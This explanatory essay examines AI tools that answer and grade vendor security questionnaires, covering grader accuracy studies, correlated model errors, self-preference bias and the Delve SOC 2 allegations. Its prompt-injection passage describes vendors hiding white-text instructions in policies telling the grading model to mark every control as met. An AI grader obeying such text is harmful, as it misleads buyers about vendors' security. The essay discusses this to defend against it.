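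More encouragingly, the models' average ratings rose and fell largely in step with the people's, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a model is uniformly lenient but ranks answers sensibly, the buyer can correct for it by lowering the score that triggers a closer look. A buyer who doesn't adjust will miss many answers that people would flag. With a trigger of 2.5, all 18 answers would have needed follow-up based on the people's averages, but only four based on the models'.

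### Agreement and chance

Many graders give a verdict instead of a number, and they can be evaluated by how often their verdicts match an expert's. This measure can overstate how good a grader is when most controls are in order. If an auditor passes 90 controls out of 100, a program that passes everything without reading the answers will agree with the auditor 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *A*ₑ, given how often each side passes a control:

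$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the auditor passes 90 controls and fails 10, while a model passes 96 and fails 4. They agree on 88 passes and 2 failures, so the observed agreement is 90%. By chance, both would pass a control 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time, so the expected agreement is 86.8%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. The model caught only two of the ten controls the auditor failed, even though it agreed with the auditor on 90% of all controls.

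Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real policies in *ReCon*. They wanted to know whether small organizations could check their security policies with models that run on an ordinary desktop processor. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on policy sets from three real organizations. Each model judged whether a set conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. Certified auditors supplied the policies and their own verdicts, which served as the correct answers. The researchers also varied how the software searched the policies, and collected 26,784 verdicts.

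| Model | Parameters (billions) | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 8 | 75.0% | 0.528 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3 | 73.4% | 0.458 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 | 68.0% | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 64.4% | 0.308 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 59.9% | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 7 | 54.6% | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 54.3% | 0.069 |
| Gemma 3n | 2 | 52.4% | 0.038 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of conforming controls that the model passed and the share of nonconforming controls that it failed. A program that passes every control gets 50%.

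The larger Granite 4.1 agreed with the auditors on 80.65% of verdicts and Mistral on 65.59%. Mistral did only about five points better than a program that passed every control, which would have reached 60.6% because the auditors passed 169 of the 279. Phi-4 agreed with the auditors less often than Mistral did, but its kappa is higher.

Models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. The published figures imply that Mistral passed nearly all the good controls, but also about nine in ten of the controls that the auditors had failed. Phi-4 caught nearly all the gaps but failed roughly four in five of the good controls. A buyer would get many false alarms from Phi-4 and few warnings of any kind from Mistral. Even Granite, the best of the eight, passed about four in ten of the controls that the auditors had failed.

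These were small models, chosen because they run on cheap hardware, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model can do. Like Saha and Shukla's PACE, ReCon tests only whether a policy's text covers a control.

### How far people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.528 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two auditors would agree with each other. Negi and colleagues describe their benchmark as expert consensus, but they report no measure of agreement between auditors. Granite would be doing about as well as could be expected if two competent auditors reading the same policy reached a kappa of only 0.6, but it would be a poor substitute for an auditor if they reached 0.9.

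Pinto and colleagues found that people disagreed widely in their ratings. On a typical answer, the participants' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44 points on the ten-point scale, larger than the 1.66-point gap between the average person and the average model. Experience made little difference: the standard deviation was 2.41 among senior staff and specialists. A vendor's rating could therefore depend heavily on who reviewed the form. Some of the spread must come from the undefined scale, and a clear rubric would probably narrow it.

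This only partly weakens the case against model graders. When people disagree at random, their errors tend to cancel out over many vendors or when several people review the same vendor, but a model that is lenient towards a certain kind of answer will be lenient every time, for every buyer who uses it.

### When experts judge the model's assessment

Some buyers may want the model to write the whole risk assessment. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) tried this for self-driving forestry machines in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 locally to protect confidential data. The model could retrieve passages from 33 documents, including a finished assessment from the railway industry. Twelve safety and cybersecurity experts, with an average of 15 years' experience, spent 10 to 15 minutes questioning the model.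 They also reviewed an assessment it had written.

None of the twelve experts found the assessment trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and nine said it lacked information they would expect, such as a description of the system. The weakest part was the numerical ratings for potential damage and level of risk, which looked arbitrary to the experts. The reasoning behind them was often missing or made no sense. This is a concern for buyers whose software produces a single risk score, because reviewers can't correct a score if it comes without reasoning they can check.

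The experts were more positive about other uses. Seven of the twelve thought elements such as the likely attackers and attack scenarios were correct. Nine saw a benefit in having a model criticize an assessment a person had already written, and ten said they would use the tool in their work. The researchers did not count how many real gaps the model found, so these results are opinions about usefulness.

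Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its failures are a poor guide to current products. The five models in the CIS Controls study all came out in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. ReCon included the recent Granite 4.1, but only in small versions. None of the three studies tested a leading model from 2026. Newer models should make fewer reading errors and give better reasons. They may not rate vendors more strictly, because the buyer partly sets the strictness in the rubric.

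### What can sway a grader

Studies have often found that models judging chatbot answers favor longer answers and, in side-by-side comparisons, whichever answer comes first. A preference for length would matter a great deal here, since an answering model can produce a confident paragraph as easily as a single word. The low ratings in the CIS Controls study could reflect such a preference, because the simulated answers were detailed and self-assured, but they could also mean that the grading model took the answers at face value. The researchers would have needed short or hesitant versions of the same answers to tell which explanation is right. They did run a preliminary test with plain yes-and-no answers, but report only that the models' ratings were coherent.

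ReCon has more direct evidence on wording. When Negi and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a loosely worded prompt, it repeated the question instead of answering. A stricter prompt fixed the format but included an instruction to choose nonconformity when uncertain, which let the weaker models default to that answer. The prompt also contained the text of the ISO requirement, and several models treated it as part of the organization's policy. Gemma 3n reported that a policy covered data masking (hiding sensitive values) when only the requirement mentioned it. A grader that makes this mistake can pass a vendor because of text in the buyer's own rubric.

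Granite's agreement with the auditors ranged from about 76% to 81%, depending on the search method. The policies and the model stayed the same, but the model read different passages.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help. In the two sample controls they examined closely, Negi and colleagues found confidence scores of 90 or 95 for passes and 30 for failures. Gemma 3 gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. Two controls are too few to generalize from, but a grader's confidence scores need to be checked against its errors, just as an answering tool's do.

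The same form can also get different grades on different runs, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Negi and colleagues set this randomness to zero. Pinto and colleagues averaged five runs and describe the models as consistent, but don't publish how much the runs differed. A buyer who runs a grader once gets neither protection. Variation also favours vendors that can resubmit. If a borderline form had a one-in-five chance of passing on each run, ten attempts with the same text would give it an 89% chance of passing at least once. The one-in-five chance is only an illustration, because the Cloud Security Alliance's launch announcement has no figure for how much Valid-AI-ted's scores vary.

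Vendors also write most of what a grader reads, and can hide instructions to the model in it. Wray and Giroux warn of this danger, called prompt injection, for agents that read vendors' websites. An attached policy could include a line in white text with an instruction to mark every control as met. A human reviewer wouldn't see the line, and wouldn't follow it even if they did. A grader may also favour text written by a similar model, though this depends on which model the vendor uses.

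### What graders do well

Vendor-risk teams are small and skip most of their suppliers, so without a model, often no one reads the answers carefully. A model can read a whole CAIQ and every page of the attached audit report in minutes. Reavis gives scale as a reason for building Valid-AI-ted, because the STAR registry already held more than 4,000 assessments in June 2025 and vendors would otherwise wait weeks for manual spot checks.

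A model can also apply one rubric to every vendor. People's ratings varied widely in the CIS Controls study, so this is an advantage if the rubric is good and the prompt stays the same. Wray and Giroux report that Mercari's reviews became more thorough and consistent, and that reviewers understood each service better. They give no measurements, but they were describing their own employer's reviews and had no grading product to sell.

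A finished report can discourage people from looking further. Mercari's reviewers stop at the summary in most cases, and a buyer who sees 250 controls marked as met may not check any of them. Graders are safer when the buyer uses them to decide what people should check, as Mercari does when low scores prompt a question to the vendor.

Grading models may be most useful for finding contradictions. Suppose row 87 of Larkfield's form says that the firm tests its systems every year, but row 212, which asks for the date of the last test, says "not available". A person who reaches row 212 an hour later may miss the conflict, but a model given the whole form can catch it. The buyer can check whether it does by planting a few contradictions in a trial form. If the software gives the model one control at a time, the model will miss the conflict, so the buyer also needs a step that compares answers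 across the form. Even that step won't find the contradiction if Larkfield's answering model has put a plausible date in row 212.

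## What happens when models are on both sides

A security engineer filling out row 87 for Larkfield by hand might remember that the colleague in charge of the penetration test had left, and answer "No". An experienced reviewer at the buyer might phone Larkfield and ask who did the last test. Both people can use information that isn't in the policy. An answering model and a grading model both depend on the same policy and lack that information unless somebody adds it.

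### The limit set by the documents

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on what such a process can achieve. Let *X* be the true state of the control (Larkfield runs the yearly test or it doesn't), *D* the vendor's documents and *G* the grade. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*D*) measures how much the documents reduce uncertainty about the control. It is zero if they would look the same either way, and at its maximum if they settle the matter. If the grade depends only on *D* and on answers drawn from *D*, then

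$$I(X;G) \le I(X;D)$$

The grade can't contain more information about the control than the documents do. Suppose a competitor has exactly the same documents as Larkfield but really does hire testers every year. The answering model gets the same input for both companies and writes the same answers, apart from random variation in wording. The grading model then has no basis for treating the two companies differently, and better models would not change that.

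The inequality sets a ceiling, and a grader may fall well short of it. A tired reviewer who skims the policy uses little of its information, while a good model can use much more. The ceiling also varies by document. A dated test report that lists findings is much better evidence of a test than a policy that requires one.

The limit no longer applies when information about the control reaches the grade by another route. For example, the buyer might scan the vendor's public servers or find a news report about a breach. A Larkfield employee who corrects a draft from memory also adds information from outside the documents. What the grading model learned in training counts as outside data only if it is about Larkfield itself, since general knowledge about security policies just helps the model interpret Larkfield's documents.

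### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a questionnaire covers 200 controls, and the vendor has 140 of them. The answering model answers yes for all 140. It also answers yes for 30 of the 60 missing controls, because the documents describe those 30 as if they were in place. The buyer receives 170 yeses, 30 of them false.

A text-only grader, which reads the answers and the attached documents, flags 10% of the false yeses, perhaps because the policies behind them are vague, and 5% of the true ones. That removes 3 false yeses and 7 true ones. If the buyer instead checks real evidence, such as test reports and readings from live systems, it might catch 80% of the false yeses while still flagging 5% of the true ones.

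| Check | Yeses the buyer accepts | False yeses among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 30 | 17.6% |
| Text-only grader | 160 | 27 | 16.9% |
| Real evidence | 139 | 6 | 4.3% |

All these rates are invented, but they show that a grader is only useful if it flags false yeses more often than true ones. If it flagged both at the same rate, 17.6% of the accepted yeses would still be false, however many it rejected. The buyer starts with about 0.67 bits of uncertainty about each yes, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The text-only grade removes about 0.004 bits, and the evidence check removes about 0.32.

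The buyer could easily miss how little the text-only grader achieved, because it reviewed every answer, flagged ten and could have written a sensible justification for each verdict.

### Errors that two models share

A buyer might add a second grader to catch what the first one misses. This helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning that both tend to fail on the same answers. Suppose each grader misses a share *m* of the false yeses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. With equal miss rates it becomes:

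$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two graders each miss half of the false yeses and their misses are independent, 25% of the false yeses get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.6, 40% get past both (0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25). The second grader then catches only a fifth of what the first one missed, instead of half.

A correlation of 0.6 is high but realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlations between 0.16 and 0.60 among nine models from seven developers, averaging 0.39. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking an answer against a policy. The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people.

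Kohli also calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. For *k* models with average correlation ρ̄, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

For the nine models this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items.

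Adding models can't fix an error that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. Larkfield's row 87 is a similar case, because every competent text-only grader will pass it if the rubric is lax.

Buying the grader from a different developer doesn't help much either. In a subset of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. One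 model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer therefore can't safely assume that two graders are independent because they come from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues show why independent errors may matter less than accuracy. Among 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of measurement it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so they may differ for written verdicts, but the formula applies to both, and lowering ρ does not change its *m*² term.

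That term is large in the 200-question example, where the text-only grader misses 90% of the false yeses. Suppose the buyer adds an equally good second grader and rejects any answer that either grader flags. The share of accepted yeses that are false then falls from 16.9% to 16.1% if the graders' errors are independent, or to 16.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

Studies of legal questions and rubrics are closer to compliance work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

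*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared current language models with Jev, a classifier that gives verdicts without writing out any reasoning, by having them grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same rubrics. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The developers' more expensive models repeated those errors too. "Wrong" means different from the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, so some of the shared errors may not be errors.

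Little of this research uses questionnaires, so it doesn't give a value of ρ for vendor reviews. The correlation could well be higher when a false yes comes from a misleading document, because every grader reads the same sentence. It may not fall as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result. Better models should make fewer reading errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

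### Graders that favour similar text

The answering model and the grading model can also make correlated errors. If both read "every system must be tested yearly" as proof that somebody tests every system, the grader will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns of the same danger when models both write and evaluate.

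Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the exam (51% to 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

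A judge may also favour its own output, a tendency known as self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it in the kind of grading buyers use, where a model marks each requirement as met or unmet. They chose requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or passing a software test. Among outputs that failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass their own than those from unrelated models. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models, although it graded 97% of the code tests correctly. On the simpler writing requirements, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

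Some of what looks like self-preference is uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

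Writing style seems to explain part of the rest. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so that no model's writing style was visible. Self-preference disappeared, but it came back when the researchers added labels naming the model that had supposedly made the selection, even when the labels were false. A buyer can therefore remove one source of bias by deleting any mention of which tool wrote the answers. Self-preference should also matter less for a "Yes" from a dropdown than for a paragraph in a comment box.

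A grading model's bias toward its own writing could put vendors whose staff still write their own answers at a disadvantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models produce their own versions. In simulated hiring, candidates whose résumé came from the same model as the grader were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Preferences between models were less consistent, and GPT-4o showed no clear preference for its own text over another model's. Telling the grader to ignore a résumé's origin, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. If questionnaire graders behave the same way, an engineer's short, accurate answer could score lower than a model's paraphrase of the policy.

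### Answers written to score well

A vendor that expects a model to grade its answers has a reason to write for that model. Its answering tool can draft several versions of a reply, run them through its own grader and submit the one that scores best. Answers can also become tailored to the grader without any intent to mislead. If a tool maker uses answers that buyers have accepted to improve its tool, the tool will favour wording that passes, whether or not those answers were true.

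In the 200-question example, suppose the vendor can reword each flagged answer once, and the new version is as likely to be flagged as the first. On average, 29.7 of the 30 false yeses are then accepted, and 17.5% of the accepted yeses are false, almost the same as with no grader. Rewording would not help the vendor pass a check of the live system.

The closest experiment with models on both sides comes from hiring. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models then graded all 5,500 letters from 1 to 10. They rewarded similarity in meaning to the job advertisement most, giving it nearly three times the weight of the next feature, readability. In a questionnaire, the equivalent is an answer that turns the buyer's question into a statement,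 such as "Yes, we engage an independent firm to test our production systems every year."

The effect was smaller when the graders had more substantive material. When they saw only the letters, those from the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's letters fell from second place to slightly below average. Even with the CV, in the worst pairing, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the choice of writing model. The smaller effect suggests that buyers should give the grader evidence along with the answers. It doesn't show that the graders could detect false claims, since the experiment did not test whether anything in a CV was true.

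A detailed, specific answer used to suggest to buyers that a specialist had spent time on it, but an answering model can produce the same detail for every question. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI made written applications so uninformative that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. Pagan and colleagues did not study vendors, but a vendor with unusually good security may have the same difficulty standing out.

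Instructions to the grader hidden in a vendor's documents are also more likely to go unnoticed when models are on both sides, because a person may never read the documents. Even the vendor's staff may not know about the instructions if they came in a document someone else wrote. Buyers can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by having the grading software treat everything a vendor submits as material to assess, never as instructions, and by having a person read a sample.

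### Old answers as new evidence

An answer that Larkfield has approved can become a source for the next questionnaire. Suppose Larkfield also publishes the answer on its trust center and in a public registry. A grading model that searches the web, as Mercari's does, could then find the claim in the policy, the questionnaire, the trust center and the registry. All four come from one sentence in the policy, so together they contain no more information about the test than the policy does.

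If three of four sources are copies of the first, a grader that counts all four as independent will be far too confident. Suppose a claim that a vendor has a control is four times as likely to appear when it's true as when it's false, and the buyer starts with even odds. One source raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Four independent sources would raise them to 256 to 1, or 99.6%. The copies add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 80%.

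Copying can also make old information look recent, for example when a registry entry from last week repeats a policy from three years ago. Answering tools could prevent this by storing the name and date of the original document with every answer. Graders could then count each original only once.

A false yes can also reach companies beyond the first buyer. Most buyers are themselves vendors, and their customers ask whether they assess their suppliers. Larkfield's buyer can truthfully say yes, and the model filling out its questionnaire may cite Larkfield's graded form as evidence that Larkfield tests its systems every year. A third company then receives Larkfield's false yes with the buyer's approval. This follows from how the tools work, but only a study of real answer libraries could show how often it happens.

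People who work on these tools have noticed the problem. In a TechRadar opinion piece published on October 1, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, Kashyap (2026) calls for security governance to replace "compliance-driven security theatre". Kashyap is senior director of governance, risk and compliance at Vanta, according to Vanta's *Beyond security theater*. Vanta sells an answering tool, so it has a commercial interest in how companies respond to the question in the title. The research on shared errors suggests that a second AI agent would be a poor check on the first if it reads only the same documents.

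### What a second model can catch

A grading model can still correct many honest mistakes. The documents set the information limit, and an answering model often passes on less than they contain. If it leaves out an exception or cites a test of the wrong product, the correct information is still in the vendor's files. A grader can find the mistake by reading those files, but probably not from the completed form alone.

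In the 200-question example, the text-only grader catches just 10% of false yeses, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose 12 of the 30 false yeses are misreadings, and the other 18 come from documents that are wrong but contain no hint of the error. A grader that catches 9 of the 12 misreadings, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, leaves 21 false yeses among the 154 remaining yeses, or 13.6%. One that catches all 12 leaves 18 among 151, or 11.9%. Both rates are improvements, but to get much lower, the buyer needs information from outside the documents.

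It is unclear how many misreadings a second model would catch. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, models judged whether one passage supports another. In a typical pair, the models' plain yes-or-no answers differed on only 16% of the more accurate model's errors. The models answered without reasoning first and were strongly inclined to say yes, so a current grader that reasons about each verdict should do better.

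Contradictions are easier to find because the buyer can recognize one without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. A buyer could do the same with "Larkfield's last penetration test took place within the past twelve months" and "Larkfield has had no penetration test in the past twelve months". A grader that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the cases in which two models had accepted the same false claim in their written verdicts.

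In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Its answers were consistent, so nobody could distinguish them from correct ones without outside information. Larkfield's policy would probably lead to this result, since it supports the false statement and contradicts the true one. An answering tool can also remove contradictions before it submits the form. That helps the buyer if Larkfield's staff investigate the contradiction, but hides the problem if the tool just changes one answer to match the other.

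The grader could be more useful if it requested something from Larkfield that the policy doesn't contain, such as the test report. If the answering model quotes the policy again, the buyer learns only that no report has arrived, but a person at Larkfield who looks for the report will find that none exists.

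## The Delve case: answers drawn from documents alleged to be false

A buyer that doubts Larkfield's "Yes" could ask for a SOC 2 report instead of the policy. An outside accountant should have checked the controls, so the report should contain information that Larkfield's own documents don't. In March 2026, an anonymous client of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that this outside check was a sham for hundreds of companies, and that Delve's AI tool answered buyers' questionnaires from untrue policies. Delve has confirmed some of the facts but denies faking anything. Press coverage from that spring reports no finding by a court, regulator or accounting body, so much of the case still rests on allegations.

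### Who writes a SOC 2 report

The anonymous client, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, sets out the normal division of work:

| Section | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor's opinion | The auditor |
| 2 | A signed statement that the report is accurate | The company |
| 3 | A description of the company, its systems and its safeguards | The company |
| 4 | The controls, with a test and a result for each | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results |
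| 5 | Anything else that may help the reader | The company |

Delve describes much the same arrangement. In *Inside Delve's Trusted Compliance Process*, Nwatu, its head of security and compliance, says that Delve's platform builds Section 3 and that an independent firm performs the final examination. DeepDelver accepts that other compliance platforms also help with Section 3. The dispute is about Section 1 and the test results in Section 4.

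The auditor must be independent, so whoever puts the controls in place can't also attest that they work. DeepDelver cites the standards of the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, which require independence in fact and in appearance. Without independence, the buyer would just have another self-assessment. Test results written before anyone has checked the controls are no better, because they will be the same whether or not the controls exist.

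Even in a properly independent report, the auditor tests only the controls listed in Section 4. DeepDelver describes a report that an established firm, Prescient Assurance, prepared for one Delve client. The tests and conclusions were specific to that client, but Section 3 contained Delve's standard text, including a claim about secure remote access that the auditor had not tested. A grading model that searches the whole file could retrieve that claim and treat it as confirmed by the auditor.

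### The leaked reports

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator backed it, and in July 2025 it raised $32 million from investors led by Insight Partners. The company was valued at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

On its website, Delve advertised an average of less than seven days to SOC 2 readiness. It also offered to find the auditor, include the audit in its price and deliver an "exception-free SOC 2 report", meaning one in which the auditor finds no failed controls. These promises are public, so they don't depend on an anonymous witness, and they sit awkwardly with independence. Nobody can know in advance what an independent auditor will find. Nwatu offers an innocent explanation, which is that Delve's staff check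 the evidence beforehand so that clients can fix problems before the auditor arrives. Still, KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) calls the choice of auditor crucial to a meaningful report, and many of Delve's clients left that choice to Delve. (KPMG has an interest here as an audit firm.)

In December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Kaushik, the chief executive, confirmed the exposure and blamed human error in a reply that DeepDelver reproduces. He called the email's claims about the audits false. DeepDelver, who works for one of the clients, then exchanged information with people at other clients and published the results in March.

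The leak yielded 575 text files: 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for typical phrases. A sentence about security software that scans devices automatically appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical one about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, described the 493 reports as "nearly identical", but a search for one sentence can't establish that. The sentence about scanning also comes from Section 3, where a template is acceptable if its contents are true.

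The stronger evidence is in Section 4. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, so an auditor had to test how each control worked over a period. DeepDelver says that all 259 had identical tests and results. In every one, the same four controls "could not be tested" because the event that would have triggered them never occurred:

- **Security incidents.** No company had reported one.
- **Changes among key staff.** No company had made a significant one.
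- **Deletion of a departing customer's data.** No company had lost a customer.
- **Cybersecurity insurance.** No company had reported a cyber incident, although an auditor can check an insurance policy without one.

An auditor may properly write this about one company, but it is very hard to believe about 259. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during a three-month audit period, the chance that none did would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. The line on security incidents was also missing the same word in every report.

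The leaked files were drafts, so auditors could in principle have replaced the results before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports that some clients had published, and says the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions even though the clients had not yet supplied a description of their company. Even a test entry with "sdf" as the company's name had produced a report. The one client that wrote its own detailed Section 3 got the same Section 4 as every other client.

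This is good evidence that software filled in the auditors' text from a template. It is weaker evidence of what the auditors did next, because an auditor who tested every control and agreed with the draft would also leave it unchanged. But an auditor who tested honestly would hardly have left the four untestable controls in place every time. DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further proof, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*.

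### From template to questionnaire answer

Delve advertised that its AI would fill out questionnaires using a client's policies and technical setup. At DeepDelver's company, the tool answered about 70% of the questions. Staff wrote the rest, with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

DeepDelver says that dozens of the tool's answers were false. One answer described the company as having mobile device management, which lets an administrator control every laptop from one place. That matched Delve's standard policy, but employees had changed the settings by hand and uploaded screenshots. Another answer included a 200-hour penetration test. Delve had put one in the contract, but the company ran only an automated vulnerability scan, and it says Delve told it that was enough. The answers also included regular drills in restoring data from backups, but the company had never held one.

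If this account is accurate, the answers matched the policies but were false yeses, like Larkfield's. Larkfield's policy at least recorded what somebody there once intended to do, whereas DeepDelver's company had adopted Delve's ready-made policies with a click. DeepDelver admits that the company knew they were inaccurate and kept them because correcting them would have taken a week.

The company's staff also noticed the false answers before a buyer did. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes. Tool makers usually present human review as the safeguard against a model's mistakes. Here the reviewers recognized the false answers but let them through because they wanted the sale, so a better confidence score would not have changed the outcome.

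The same claims appeared on the company's trust center. DeepDelver says that Delve let the company publish a page listing controls as completed before it had done any work. Marking controls as complete before the work starts is a false statement. Of 322 public pages belonging to clients that had only SOC 2 listed, 321 showed the same 51 controls, though identical lists could reflect a standard program.

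A grading model that looked for corroboration would have found it in the policy, on the trust center and in Section 3 of the SOC 2 report, all of which came from Delve's templates. If the allegations are true, Section 4 came from a template too, but a sensible grader would have given it the most weight because it carried an auditor's authority.

### When buyers asked for the documents

According to DeepDelver, quite a few large buyers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report or trust center and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment.

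The company had no test report. Staff could not answer most of the follow-up questions honestly without putting the deals at risk, so they rushed to put real controls in place. The company lost several deals while the reviews dragged on, but saved a few. DeepDelver estimates that becoming compliant with Delve had taken about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee, and that doing the work properly took more than 200 hours.

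Asking for a document works best when the document is hard to produce without doing what it describes. The request for a penetration-test report was therefore a better check than the request for a risk assessment. Nobody could produce the report without running a test or forging the report. The company did have a risk assessment, because Delve supplied ten standard risks that clients could accept unchanged, and a buyer would have had to notice that it contained nothing specific to the company. Delve's platform also supplied text for the minutes of board meetings, so a request for minutes would have been just as easy to satisfy.

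This is one company's experience, told by someone with a grievance. It is more believable for being unflattering to the company itself.

### Delve's defence

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* answers the main allegations one by one:

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditors' conclusions | Delve provides an editable draft, and licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report |
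| The auditors sign whatever they receive | They are established, independent firms, and clients can choose their own |
| Nearly all the reports share the same text | Overlap is normal when companies adopt standard controls, and the auditors provide the templates |
| Pre-filled minutes and forms are fake evidence | They are starting points, and clients are responsible for correcting them |
| Only 14 integrations collect data automatically | Delve supports more than 120 |

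Companies that adopt the same controls will have similar lists of controls, and often similar descriptions, but their test results should still differ because those depend on what happened at each company. A result written before the test is uninformative, whether Delve or the auditor wrote the template.

Delve had earlier told clients, in Nwatu's article, that "No two audit reports are the same." DeepDelver calls this a lie, but it may be literally true, since both sides agree that details such as the network diagram and the organization chart varied from client to client. The sentence doesn't address whether the tests varied, which is what a buyer needed to know.

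Clients bear some of the responsibility, especially one that knew its policies were wrong. However, Delve's website advertised its ready-made policies as "Customized to you". The policies' wording made the problem worse, because a template that says the company "has a mobile device management (MDM) system in place" is false until the client installs one. If the template had left a blank for the client to describe how it manages laptops, the questionnaire tool would have had no statement to base a "yes" on.

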